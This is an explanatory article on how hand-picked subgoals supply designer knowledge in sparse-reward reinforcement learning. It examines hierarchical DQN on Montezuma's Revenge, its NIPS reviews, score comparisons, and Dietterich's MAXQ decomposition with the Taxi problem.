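# Hand-specified subgoals as designer knowledge in sparse-reward reinforcement learning

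## Sparse rewards and the use of subgoals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error, without being shown the right actions. After each action, the agent's surroundings (the environment) change and return a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the agent comes to favour the actions that led to more reward in the long run. This works well when rewards are frequent but badly when they are sparse (zero at almost every step and positive only after a long correct sequence of actions), because an agent that has never received a reward cannot tell a useful action from a useless one. A person who knows the task can help by choosing subgoals, which are intermediate conditions for the agent to bring about on the way to the task's goal.

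Five terms recur throughout the field. A state is the situation at one moment: in a video game, the positions of the player's figure, the enemies and the keys. An action is one of the moves open to the agent in that state, such as a push of the joystick. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives each action a probability in each state. The agent tries to maximise the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

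$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 100 that arrives on the 200th step from now adds only about 13.5 to the return. A value function, $v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$, gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows policy $\pi$. Most algorithms learn by estimating such values. When the agent finds a reward, its estimate goes up for the state just before the reward, then for the state before that, and so on backwards, but until then there is no reward to pass back.

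### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

The usual example of a sparse reward is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game in which an explorer collects treasure in a series of rooms, 24 to a level. The explorer starts high up in the first room, with a closed door in each upper corner and a key out of reach on the left. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the steps to reach the key: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole (other authors call it a rope), jump onto a raised platform, climb down a second ladder, walk left and jump over an enemy, then climb a third ladder. The explorer loses a life by touching the enemy, a skull that patrols the floor, or by walking off a platform. The key is worth 100 points, the first points of the game. The explorer then has to retrace most of the route to reach one of the doors, and opening it earns 300 points.

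An untrained agent starts with more or less random actions. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) write its chance of reaching the key as the product of the chances of completing five steps, which are getting down the first ladder, down the rope, down the second ladder, over the skull and up the third ladder. If each step succeeded one time in ten (a made-up figure), the agent would reach the key once in 100,000 tries. They put the actual rate for uniformly random play at about one reward in half a million steps.

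They also use a toy problem to show how quickly such odds worsen. An agent walks along a cliff of $N$ states. In each state, one action moves it a step forward and the other drops it off the edge, returning it to the start. Only reaching the far end gives a reward. The number of steps random play needs to get there is on the order of $2^N$, so it doubles with each added state and is about a million for $N = 20$.

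Early agents scored close to zero in this game. In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues report that the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action from the screen's pixels, scored 0, and that Gorila, a version of DQN that runs on many machines in parallel, averaged 4.16. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports a steady 0 for A3C, another standard algorithm, after more than 200 million frames. At one reward per half million steps, a purely random player would have found the key between 100 and 400 times in that many frames, depending on whether a step covers four frames or one. So an agent probably has to reach the reward more often than that to learn from it.

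People do not start from random actions. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) points out that a human player on a ladder uses only up and down, and does not have to discover this by experiment. Human players have also seen keys and doors before. Much of the work on this game amounts to finding a substitute for that knowledge or giving some of it to the agent.

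### Bonuses, progress rewards and subgoals

Researchers usually help an agent with sparse rewards by giving it extra reward for visiting new states, giving it extra reward for making progress, or splitting it into two levels and giving the lower one subgoals to reach.

Pay for going somewhere new goes by the name of exploration bonus. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give the general form, which replaces the task's reward $e_t$ with

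$$r_t = e_t + i_t .$$

The first term is the extrinsic reward, which comes from the task itself, such as points in the game. The second is the bonus, which is higher in unfamiliar states. In the simplest version, $i_t = 1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, where $n(s)$ counts the visits to state $s$, so the bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Screen images rarely repeat exactly, so Burda and colleagues replace the count with a prediction error. They train one network to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights, and it predicts badly on screens unlike those it has trained on.

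Exploration bonuses have helped agents get much further in Montezuma's Revenge. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), an agent with a bonus had seen 15 rooms after 50 million frames, while the same agent without one had seen two. The best agent of Burda and colleagues often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. These bonuses are attractive mainly because they require almost no information about the game. But an agent can find novelty without making progress on the task, and some bonuses draw it to anything unpredictable, such as a television showing static in the standard thought experiment.

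Reward shaping adds rewards for progress to the task's own reward so that the agent learns faster. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* tested it in the first room by rewarding the agent for reaching hand-picked locations along the route. The agent then left the room consistently, with a mean score of 400, while plain A3C had scored nothing. This approach requires a designer who knows which locations to pick. The designer must also make sure that the added rewards do not change what the agent ends up doing, a risk that one form, potential-based shaping, provably avoids.

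The remaining approach, hierarchy, separates the reward for subgoals from the reward for the task. The agent has two levels. The upper level, the meta-controller, observes the state and picks a subgoal, such as reaching the key, from a fixed set called the subgoal menu. The lower level, the controller, then chooses the individual joystick moves. After every move, a completion test (a rule or a small program) checks whether the explorer has reached the key. If so, the controller receives an intrinsic reward, which is generated inside the agent regardless of the game's score, and the meta-controller picks the next subgoal. Many papers also call exploration bonuses intrinsic rewards, but here the term covers only the reward for reaching a subgoal. The meta-controller learns only from extrinsic reward, the total points earned while the controller was acting. Kulkarni and colleagues built their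 hierarchical DQN on this pattern. In the wider literature, a course of action that lasts several steps, with rules for where it may start, which actions to take and when it ends, is called an option.

The cliff walk shows how much a subgoal can reduce the number of attempts needed. Take 20 states and put a subgoal at the tenth. A random agent gets that far about once in $2^{10}$, or 1,024, attempts. Once the controller has learned the first half, the second half takes about another 1,024 attempts, for a total of roughly two thousand instead of a million. The knowledge that the tenth state was a good place to aim for came from the designer, not the agent.

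In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) conclude that structure from a human expert can make an agent's decisions dramatically easier, but that structure which fits the task badly can slow learning or rule out the best policy. For example, a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors doesn't have to learn the motor control, but the skill is not enough for a door that sticks and needs an odd push and jiggle. Restricting an agent to a fixed set of subgoals may leave it unable to represent the best policy, whereas an agent that chooses every primitive action can represent that policy in principle, though it may never find it.

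### The chess warning

Researchers have long known the danger of rewarding intermediate steps. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook illustrates it with chess. A chess program should earn reward only for winning, because if it also earned reward for captures, it could learn to pursue pieces "even at the cost of losing the game". In their view, the reward should specify what the agent is to achieve, and advice on how to achieve it belongs in the agent's starting policy or its initial estimate of the value function. They acknowledge that when rewards are sparse, designers are tempted to reward what look like important intermediate steps.

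The warning does not obviously apply to an agent with two levels. In chess, for example, a meta-controller rewarded only for wins might choose between capturing a piece, guarding the king and controlling the centre. It can learn to choose captures only in positions where they help it win, so the extrinsic reward still guides the choice of subgoal. The controller, however, earns its intrinsic reward for the capture itself and may give up a queen for a pawn. And if the designer offered only captures as subgoals, the meta-controller could not choose anything better, however much it learned.

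The first question about hand-picked subgoals is whether hierarchy removes the work of specifying a task or moves it into the design of the subgoals. The second is whether hand-picked subgoals invite the same exploits and distortions as rewards added for progress.

### Designer knowledge

Designer knowledge here means information about a particular task that the designer supplies and the agent does not learn. A programmer supplies it when she puts the key on the list of subgoals because she knows that keys open doors, or when she writes a program that finds the ladders on the screen. A discount rate of 0.99 and a general preference for unfamiliar states do not count, because both would work just as well in a game she had never seen. The extrinsic reward does not count either, because it defines the task. Some cases are borderline, such as a choice of image size that happens to suit one game.

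An engineer who needs a robot to work by next month should use whatever she knows about the job, including useful subgoals. Researchers looking for general methods have a different concern. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) object that "to give the agent its subgoals is to assume what should be discovered", and that a method of this kind is only as general as the subgoals it receives. Their objection is sound when a method is claimed to be general, but an engineer with a single task to solve need not make that claim. In either case, comparisons of results should take the supplied knowledge into account.

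Go-Explore is an algorithm that remembers the states it has visited and returns to them to explore further. Uber's *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* contrasts its success with ordinary algorithms, which usually fail to get out of the first room. Irpan (2018), in *go explore*, notes that the algorithm reached about 35,000 points when it told states apart using only a shrunken screen image. The advertised 2,000,000 depended on using the explorer's position, the current room, the level and the number of keys held. Both results are real, but a reader who sees only the larger one will credit the algorithm with some of its designers' knowledge of the game.

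A table of several agents' scores reads differently when it also lists the outside information each agent used. Salimans and Chen's agent, for example, starts each episode at a point in a recorded human game, at first near the end and then progressively earlier.

| Agent | Score in Montezuma's Revenge | Information about the game from outside |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, as given by Kulkarni and colleagues | 0 | none |
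| DQN with a bonus, in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* | 2,461 after 50 million frames | none |
| A3C with progress rewards, in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* | 400 | hand-picked locations in the first room |
| Hierarchical DQN, Kulkarni and colleagues | about 400 | objects as subgoals, and a custom object detector |
| Restarts from a demonstration, Salimans and Chen | 74,500 | one recorded game of about 15 minutes |
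| Go-Explore with a shrunken screen, Irpan | about 35,000 | almost none |
| Go-Explore with game variables, Irpan | 2,000,000 | position, room, level, keys held |

Even so, the rows are only roughly comparable, because the agents trained for very different lengths of time and the test rules also affect scores. When Salimans and Chen made their agent repeat its previous action at random a quarter of the time, its average score fell from 74,500 to 10,000. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) notes that the skull disappears after one collision, so an agent with several lives can lose one to remove the skull and then walk past, while an agent with a single life has to learn to jump over it.

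The same paper suggests that, for tasks with sparse rewards, a sophisticated learning algorithm may matter less than an effective decomposition of the task, however the agent gets it. The evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from only a few tasks. If this is right, though, a good score from an agent with hand-picked subgoals largely reflects how well a person divided up the task.

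## How hierarchical DQN used objects as subgoals

Hierarchical DQN (h-DQN) is a two-level agent with a deep Q-network at each level. Kulkarni and colleagues tested it on an artificial problem with six states, where every state was a possible subgoal, and on the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where the possible subgoals were objects on the screen. They put the paper online in 2016 and revised it for NIPS 2016, a machine-learning conference, which released the paper's six anonymous reviews.

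### The algorithm

The meta-controller chooses a subgoal $g$, and the controller acts until the agent reaches $g$ or the episode ends, for example because the explorer dies. After each action, a part of the agent called the internal critic checks whether the agent has reached $g$ and gives the controller an intrinsic reward $r$ of 1 if it has and 0 if not.

Each level learns action values. An action value is the return the agent can expect if it makes a certain choice now and the best choices from then on. For the controller the choice is an action $a$, and its value depends on the current subgoal:

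$$Q_1^*(s,a;g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_1^*(s_{t+1}, a'; g) \,\right]$$

For the meta-controller the choice is the subgoal itself:

$$Q_2^*(s,g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, F + \gamma \max_{g'} Q_2^*(s_{t+N}, g') \,\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions the controller took before it stopped, and $F$ is the total extrinsic reward from those actions. The intrinsic reward appears only in the controller's equation and the extrinsic reward only in the meta-controller's, so the 100 points for the key do not train the controller directly.

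Suppose the explorer goes to the bottom-right ladder, then to the key and then to a door. The numbers of steps here are made up:

| Subgoal | Steps | Intrinsic reward (trains the controller) | Extrinsic reward (trains the meta-controller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-right ladder | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Key | 60 | 1 | 100 |
| Door | 100 | 1 | 300 |

The controller stores 210 experiences from this episode, one for each action, while the meta-controller stores three. Each network trains on random samples from its own memory. With $\gamma = 0.99$, choosing the door at the end is worth 300 to the meta-controller. Choosing the key just before is worth $100 + 0.99 \times 300 = 397$, and choosing the ladder at the start is worth $0.99 \times 397$, or about 393.

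The meta-controller's discount applies once per subgoal, however many steps the subgoal takes. One NIPS reviewer called this an error. In the standard theory, a subgoal that takes $N$ steps multiplies all later rewards by $\gamma^N$, and points earned during the subgoal are discounted too. By that rule, the first choice in the example would be worth about 70 instead of 393. The published paper keeps the formula and adds that the discounting runs over sequences of goals. The formula therefore gives no advantage to a quick subgoal over a slow one, and it slightly favors routes with fewer subgoals. This probably mattered little for the score in the first room, where every successful route earns the same points.

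Both levels explore by choosing at random some of the time. The meta-controller starts with purely random choices and makes fewer of them as training goes on. The controller has a separate exploration rate for each subgoal. In the published version, this rate is 10% if the controller succeeds in more than 90% of its attempts and 100% otherwise, but all the rates also fall to 10% over time. A controller that acts entirely at random will never reach the key in more than 90% of its attempts, so the rates for the harder subgoals must fall mainly through this gradual decrease. One reviewer liked the idea of tying exploration to success and wanted it properly defined and tested.

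### The six-state chain

The artificial problem is a row of states, $s_1$ to $s_6$, and the agent starts in $s_2$. Moving left always works, but moving right works half the time and otherwise takes the agent left. The episode ends at $s_1$, with a reward of 1 if the agent has been to $s_6$ and 0.01 if it has not. An agent that picks left or right at random reaches $s_6$ in one episode out of 121 on average.

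Kulkarni and colleagues tested a version of h-DQN without deep networks against Q-learning, the standard algorithm that DQN builds on. Over ten runs, Q-learning settled on walking straight to $s_1$ for a reward of 0.01, while the hierarchical agent averaged about 0.13. Its meta-controller learned to choose $s_4$, $s_5$ or $s_6$ as goals, which brought the agent to $s_6$ more often.

The hierarchical agent did reasonably well with an average reward of 0.13, although a reviewer remarked that this looked far from the best achievable result. The best policy, which is to keep trying to go right until $s_6$ and then turn back, reaches $s_6$ one time in five and averages 0.208. But exploration never fell below 10% in these runs, and if one action in ten is random, this policy averages only about 0.17.

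The baseline's result is odder, because Q-learning earned less after training than purely random play would, which is about 0.018 per episode. The same reviewer also objected that the paper treats $s_2$ before and after a visit to $s_6$ as one state, and this probably explains the result. If the agents saw only their position, Q-learning could not have solved the problem however much it explored. Every reward arrives on the step from $s_2$ to $s_1$, so with discounting the states further right always have lower values than $s_2$, and the agent never has a reason to go there.

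The hierarchical agent can get around this. In $s_6$, its meta-controller can choose $s_1$ as the next subgoal, and it then receives the full reward of 1 for that single choice. Keeping the same subgoal over several steps acts as a memory. The experiment was meant to demonstrate better exploration, but part of the gap between 0.13 and 0.01 may therefore come from this memory instead.

In the chain task, the agent could choose any state as a subgoal, including $s_1$, which ends the episode, and it learned which ones helped. The task is therefore some evidence that a hierarchy can help without hand-picked subgoals, although another reviewer called the problem "so trivial it is uninteresting".

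### The objects in the first room

Listing every state is not an option in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent receives the screen as an image of 84 by 84 pixels, so even a menu of places for the explorer to stand could have up to 7,056 entries, many of them in mid-air. Kulkarni and colleagues used objects instead, on the grounds that infants also seem to see the world as made up of objects. Their plot of the agent's choices names six:

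| Subgoal | Points from the game |
|---|---|
| Key | 100 |
| Top-left door | 300 if the explorer has the key, otherwise 0 |
| Top-right door | 300 if the explorer has the key, otherwise 0 |
| Middle ladder | 0 |
| Bottom-right ladder | 0 |
| Bottom-left ladder | 0 |

The game gives points for the key and the doors, so a designer could choose them as subgoals just by reading the scoring rules. The ladders earn no points and are included only because of where they lead, so an agent that knew only the score would have no reason to aim for them.

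The waypoints matter most early in training. A controller that acts almost at random is very unlikely to get from the starting platform to the key, but it sometimes reaches the middle ladder and starts on the next subgoal from there. Each ladder it learns to reach makes the next one easier to reach, much like the subgoal halfway along the cliff walk.

The six subgoals do not include the skull or the rope. The paper mentions the skull only as the thing that kills the explorer. Neither version of the paper lists everything the object detector found, so it is not clear whether the detector ignored the skull or a person removed it afterwards. A list of all the visible objects would presumably have included the skull, and an agent that chose it as a subgoal would have learned to run into an enemy.

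The list of candidate subgoals was also short, and almost every object on it was useful. The three ladders, the key and one door all lie on a single winning route, and the remaining object is another door that gives the same reward. As the published paper points out, the agent "is still required to learn which of these candidates are worth pursuing", but there was not much to learn. If the controller could reliably reach any of the six objects, a meta-controller that picked among them at random would pick the key after six choices on average and then a door after three more, for the full 400 points. The hard part was teaching the controller to reach the objects.

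### Training and results

In the first phase of training on the game, which lasted about 2.3 million steps, the meta-controller chose subgoals at random while the controller learned to reach them. In the second phase, both levels learned together for another 2 million steps. By the end, the agent was earning around 400 points per episode. *Deep Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018), a follow-up with its own predefined subgoals, gives 400 as the total available on the first screen, so h-DQN was collecting nearly all the points there.

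The agent learned to reach the middle ladder and the right-hand door first, and the key and the bottom ladders later. In a sample run, the meta-controller first chooses the key, and the skull kills the explorer. The meta-controller then chooses the bottom-right ladder, the key and the top-right door, and the controller reaches all three.

One NIPS reviewer asked why the trained agent did not choose the ladders more often than the key, since the route to the key runs over them. Discounting may partly explain this. The agent needed the ladders as waypoints during training, but once the controller can reach the key in one go, choosing the key directly is worth 397 in the example above, compared with 393 for stopping at a ladder first.

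The paper's learning curve shows h-DQN climbing to 400 over 2 million steps while DQN stays at zero, but it covers only the joint phase, not the 2.3 million steps of pre-training. Two million steps is also very little for an agent without help. At Salimans and Chen's estimate of one reward per half a million random steps, DQN would have come across the key about four times. A flat line at zero is therefore expected, and it is little evidence of how DQN would do with longer training.

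### What people supplied for the game

The agent's most substantial outside help was the object detector. Kulkarni and colleagues write in the first version of the paper that they built a custom detector to provide "plausible object candidates" because finding objects in images without supervision was still an open problem. Before the agent has learned anything, the detector reduces the pixels to a handful of places worth visiting. A designer has to rewrite or extend it for new environments. A reviewer asked what would happen when the agent met new kinds of object, and the paper does not answer the question.

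To test whether a subgoal was complete, the critic used triples of the form (first object, relation, second object). In this game, the first object was always the explorer and the relation was always "reaches", so the agent chose only the second object. According to the published version, the critic then compared the positions of the two objects. The 2017 survey *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* describes the subgoals as states in which the explorer collides with a certain type of object.

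This test is less strict than the game's scoring, because the critic gives the controller its reward of 1 when the explorer reaches a door without the key, even though the door stays shut. This is why the right-hand door could be one of the first subgoals the agent mastered. The meta-controller has to learn from the score that the key must come before the door. *SDRL* (2018), which used h-DQN as its baseline, tied each subtask to a logical description of the states before and after it instead of to an object. Someone has to write these descriptions, but they can distinguish standing at a door from opening it.

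Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the scheme would carry over to other games. In Asteroids, the agent could earn intrinsic reward when a bullet reaches an asteroid, or when the ship never reaches one. This example works, but it relies on a person knowing that bullets should hit asteroids and ships should avoid them. Other games could use the same format, but a person would have to choose the entries for each one.

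The controller also received a mask, an extra image marking the current subgoal's position on the screen. With the mask, a single network can serve all six subgoals, and it does not have to learn what a key looks like to move toward it. According to the paper, sharing a network lets what the controller learns for one subgoal help with the others. One reviewer wanted evidence for this, such as a comparison with separate networks, but the published version does not include that comparison.

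The two-phase schedule is a borderline case of designer knowledge. Practising random subgoals before choosing among them would make sense in many games, but it only works if the list of subgoals is short enough for the controller to practise each one often. Each of six objects is chosen about a sixth of the time, but if the subgoals were thousands of possible positions, most would hardly ever be chosen.

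The agent learned the joystick moves, the timing of the jump over the skull and the order of the subgoals, which saved Kulkarni and colleagues real work. But they had to write a program that finds ladders, keys and doors, and a rule for when the explorer has reached one. For this room, hierarchy moved part of the work of specifying the task into choosing the possible subgoals and defining when each is reached.

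### The criticism in 2016

All six NIPS reviewers saw promise in combining a hierarchy with deep networks, and several said that people had chosen the subgoals. They disagreed about how much this mattered. One wrote of "a little bit of handcrafting" and was content with it. Another thought the field's main problem was extracting a hierarchy from data automatically, and that the paper left much of that work to the engineer. This reviewer did not consider that a major flaw in itself but wanted the authors to discuss the paper's limitations with this in mind.

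The harshest reviewer called the paper "purposefully opaque" about its subgoals. The reviewer thought it made hand-defined goals look as if some form of object detection had learned them, and added that openly admitting the manual work would not have weakened the paper, since the agent still learned how to use the goals.

It goes too far to accuse the hierarchical DQN paper of hiding the designers' help. The first version plainly describes a custom-built object detector, and its conclusion names the automatic separation of objects from raw pixels as a missing component. The published version lists automatic object discovery among the things the agent would need for the whole game. Other researchers also noticed the help. The 2017 survey reports the score of about 400, then notes that the method must rely on some way of detecting objects.

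The complaint about vagueness is much stronger. Reviewers asked how many objects there were, whether two ladders counted as two subgoals, and whether the program found them in the pixels or read their positions from the console's memory. A program that reads exact coordinates from memory gives the agent far more reliable information than one that searches a blurry image. The published version explains the exploration rule and the critic more fully, but it replaces the first version's "custom object detector" with "custom pipeline", which is less specific. The labels on a plot are still the paper's clearest statement of which objects could be subgoals.

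Some of the missing details could affect whether the method works. A reviewer asked what happens if the meta-controller chooses the key after the explorer has already picked it up. In the published algorithm, a subgoal ends only when the agent reaches it or the episode ends, so the controller would keep pursuing the missing key until the explorer died. The paper does define the available subgoals as those currently possible, so the program may have removed the key from the list. If so, a person supplied that rule too. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) avoids the problem by limiting the number of actions per subgoal, after which the upper level has to choose again.

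Two reviewers also objected to the term "intrinsic motivation", which usually refers to drives such as curiosity or novelty-seeking. Their objection was fair, because the controller's reward is intrinsic only in the sense that the agent generates it. The agent did not come up with the goal of reaching ladders. Both reviewers saw the deep networks, rather than the two levels, as the new element. They and a third reviewer complained that the paper overlooked a long history of similar systems, with examples going back to 1992.

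The most serious weakness is the comparison with other agents. DQN and Gorila had no detector, no mask and no reward for reaching a ladder. A score of 400 against 0 shows that hierarchy and knowledge of the objects together make a large difference, but not how much of it is due to hierarchy. Kulkarni and colleagues did not run a fairer baseline, such as a single-level DQN given the mask or extra reward for reaching the same six objects.

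The progress-reward agent in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* comes close to that missing baseline. It had a single level and hand-picked locations to reach, and it also scored 400. The tie doesn't show which approach is better, because the two agents used different learning algorithms and amounts of training, and 400 is the maximum score in the room. It does suggest that the choice of places to reach mattered more in this room than the number of levels.

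## What a designer decides in specifying a subgoal

Kulkarni and colleagues gave hierarchical DQN a list of objects and a rule for when the explorer had reached one. A complete specification of a subgoal involves six decisions:

- which conditions are on the subgoal menu
- how the program tests for completion
- where the agent may attempt the subgoal
- how good each possible end state is
- in what order the agent may pursue the subgoals
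- when each level of the agent trains

A designer cannot really skip any of these decisions, because the program will follow some default if she does. If she sets no training schedule, for example, all the levels train together.

### MAXQ and the Taxi problem

Dietterich (2008), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, gives the fullest formal account of such a specification. In his method, MAXQ, a programmer divides a task into subtasks that can call one another like the subroutines of a computer program, and the agent learns a policy for each. A subtask $i$ is a triple $\langle T_i, A_i, \tilde{R}_i \rangle$:

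- $T_i$, the termination predicate, is a true-or-false test on the state. The subtask can run only while the test is false, and it stops when the test becomes true.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions the subtask may use, which can be primitive actions or other subtasks.
- $\tilde{R}_i$, the pseudo-reward function, gives a number for each state in which the subtask may end, with higher numbers for better endings. MAXQ uses these numbers only to train that subtask and keeps them out of its estimates of the task's own reward.

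The termination predicate determines both when a subtask is complete and where it may start. The permitted actions determine which choices are available, and together with the termination predicate they fix much of the order in which subtasks run. The triple that defines a subtask does not include the training schedule.

Dietterich's running example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. A passenger waits at one of four marked squares and wants to go to one of the four. The taxi can move in four directions, pick the passenger up or put the passenger down. The 25 taxi positions, 5 passenger locations (the marked squares and the taxi itself) and 4 destinations give 500 states. The reward is −1 for every action, with an additional +20 for a delivery and −10 for an illegal pickup or putdown.

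He divides the task into four subtasks:

| Subtask | Stops when | May use |
|---|---|---|
| Root (the whole task) | the passenger is at the destination | Get, Put |
| Get | the passenger is in the taxi | Navigate, Pickup |
| Put | the passenger is not in the taxi | Navigate, Putdown |
| Navigate(*t*) | the taxi is at marked square *t* | North, South, East, West |

Suppose the taxi is one move from the passenger, who is seven moves from the destination. Including the pickup and putdown, the trip takes ten actions and earns a reward of 20 − 10 = 10. MAXQ stores this value in parts: −1 for the move, −1 for the pickup that completes Get, and 12 for the delivery that follows. The −1 for the move belongs to Navigate, whose values don't depend on the passenger, so Get and Put can share them.

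The original reward consists of three numbers and the rules for what counts as a delivery or an illegal action. The agent still needs this reward under the hierarchy, for which the programmer also writes four termination predicates, ten entries in the lists of permitted actions, and two instructions that set Navigate's destination. The pseudo-rewards can all be zero because each subtask has only one way to end.

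MAXQ learned faster than Q-learning only when the programmer also specified what each subtask could ignore. Ordinary Q-learning stores 3,000 values for this problem, one for each of six actions in 500 states. MAXQ stores 14,000 if every subtask takes the whole state into account, but only 632 if each subtask ignores what is irrelevant to it. Navigate, for example, can ignore the passenger, because the programmer knows that carrying one makes no difference to the driving. In a harder version of the problem, MAXQ with these simplifications reached the best policy its hierarchy allows in about 40,000 steps, and Q-learning needed roughly twice as many to do equally well. Without the simplifications, MAXQ took longer to converge than Q-learning.

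### The menu

To choose a set of subgoals, a designer has to know which intermediate conditions lead to the reward. Dietterich considers a taxi task with a fuel tank, a filling station and a penalty of −20 for running out of fuel. An agent with only the original subtasks could never refuel, because none of them includes the Fillup action. The programmer has to add a Refuel subtask.

The designer also has to assign the out-of-fuel penalty to Root. Otherwise a move inside Navigate would occasionally incur an extra penalty of 20, which would be unpredictable unless Navigate's state included the fuel level. Dietterich found it easy to divide the reward this way in every problem he studied, and he left an automatic method to future research.

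Even a complete set of subtasks can rule out the best policy if the agent must finish each subtask before choosing another. In the harder version of the Taxi problem, moves sometimes go sideways, and the passenger changes destination with probability 0.3 once the taxi has moved one square. A taxi that has started the Navigate subtask must still drive to the old destination before it can choose again. Q-learning does not commit to subtasks and eventually finds a better policy. Dietterich removed the disadvantage by gradually letting the agent reconsider its choice of subtask more often, until it did so after every action.

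Some menus of subgoals require much less knowledge of the task. In Leslie Kaelbling's earlier method, which Dietterich rebuilt in MAXQ, an agent has to get from any square of a 10-by-10 maze to any other, and the subgoals are 12 arbitrarily chosen landmarks. In one example, the route through the landmarks takes 18 steps, while the shortest route takes 10. But the agent heads for a landmark only until it enters a new region of the maze, then chooses again, so it bypasses most of them. With this rule, the MAXQ version came within about one step of the best possible average.

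Arbitrary landmarks work in the maze because every goal is a place, and every place is near some landmark. In Montezuma's Revenge, a designer could cover the first room with landmarks and still omit the most important condition, holding the key.

### The completion test

To write the completion test, the designer has to know how to recognize a condition in the data available to the program, and she has to anticipate easier, unintended ways of passing the test. Dietterich ran into this second problem with a maze of hallways and intersections that Ron Parr had designed. One subtask was to leave a hallway by entering an intersection. Dietterich had to specify that it must be a different intersection from the one the agent had just left, because otherwise the agent could pass the test by taking one step back.

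The designer also wanted a subtask that would take one step back from an obstacle and five steps to the side. A MAXQ test depends only on the current state, so it cannot count steps. He instead recorded the starting position and tested whether the agent had moved at least one square back and three squares sideways. This is not quite the same instruction, and it requires the program to have access to the agent's coordinates.

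### Where the agent may attempt a subgoal

A subgoal is often only possible in certain states, and the designer has to know which. In the Taxi problem, Put cannot run while the taxi is empty. An agent without this rule has to learn from penalties of −10 not to attempt a drop-off before a pickup. Dietterich's MAXQ agents all did better than Q-learning at the start of training, which he attributes to restrictions of this kind.

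Symbolic planning, which searches for sequences of actions using logical descriptions, makes the starting conditions explicit. *What Should I Do Now?* (Gordon, Fox and Farhadi, 2019) combines a planner with learned components for household tasks in simulated rooms, such as putting a bowl in the microwave. Every planner action has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and effects, which are true afterwards. To open an object, for example, the agent must be near it, and the object must be openable and closed. The effect is that the object is no longer closed.

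Given a complete set of such descriptions, the planner can work out the order of the steps by itself. But both the descriptions and the agent's observations have to be correct. If the designer forgot to state that the agent must be near the microwave to open it, the planner could produce a plan to open it from across the room.

### The value of each end state

Most subgoals can end in more than one way, and some endings leave the agent in a better position than others. In Dietterich's example, a robot is in a room with an upper and a lower door, both leading to a second room that contains the goal. Each move gives a reward of −1. The goal is 2 moves away from just outside the upper door and 6 moves away from just outside the lower one.

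Suppose the programmer defines the subtask as leaving the room and gives both doors a pseudo-reward of 0. The robot then learns to use whichever door is closer. In a made-up example, the lower door is 3 moves from the robot and 6 from the goal, and the upper door is 5 from the robot and 2 from the goal. The robot takes the lower door and needs 9 moves in all instead of 7. With pseudo-rewards of −6 for the lower door and −2 for the upper, it would choose the upper door. But a programmer who knows those numbers already knows how far the goal is from each door, which is part of what the robot was supposed to learn.

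Dietterich acknowledges that defining the predicate and the pseudo-reward correctly "essentially requires guessing the value function of the optimal policy" wherever the subtask can end. If the guesses are wrong, MAXQ still finds a recursively optimal policy, in which each subtask's policy is optimal given the policies of the subtasks it calls, but the overall policy may be much worse than the best one the hierarchy allows.

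In practice he used a simpler rule, in which the programmer gives a pseudo-reward of 0 to endings that count as goals and a constant such as −100 to every other ending. This worked very well on his test problems, but the constant has to suit the task. If each move has a reward of −1 and the goal is 150 moves away, a robot next to a bad ending gets a higher total, counting the pseudo-reward, by ending there than by going to the goal.

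A designer can also count the wrong endings as goals. Suppose the robot can move back west, and the programmer defines the second room's subtask as successful if the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. Dietterich calls this a very natural definition, since it closely resembles the one for the first room. But from most positions a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back through the door, leaves the first room again as instructed, and repeats this forever. Counting only the goal as success fixes the problem. Dietterich warns that such bugs can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

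The agent can also improve the guesses itself. In a method by Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin, which Dietterich discusses, the agent solves all the subtasks using the programmer's initial values, calculates how good each ending was, and starts again with the corrected values. It eventually finds the best policy the hierarchy allows, but solving the whole problem repeatedly may take as long as solving it without subtasks.

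### The order

To fix the order of subgoals, a designer must know which subgoals depend on others. The designer can record these dependencies in a reward machine, a diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. Han, Dastani and Wang (2024), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks*, describe one for an agent that has to collect coffee and mail and bring them to an office. The machine has five stages: nothing collected, only coffee, only mail, both, and delivered. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the office only if it has both items. Given the current stage, the agent can learn to walk to the office in one stage and away from it in another.

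Such diagrams grow quickly. In another of their tasks, the agent must collect four packages in any order and go to the office. To track which packages the agent has, a reward machine needs $2^4 = 16$ stages, plus one for delivery. A designer could save effort by prescribing one of the 24 possible orders, but the agent would then have to follow it even when another order was shorter. In the coffee and mail task, the better order depends on where the agent starts.

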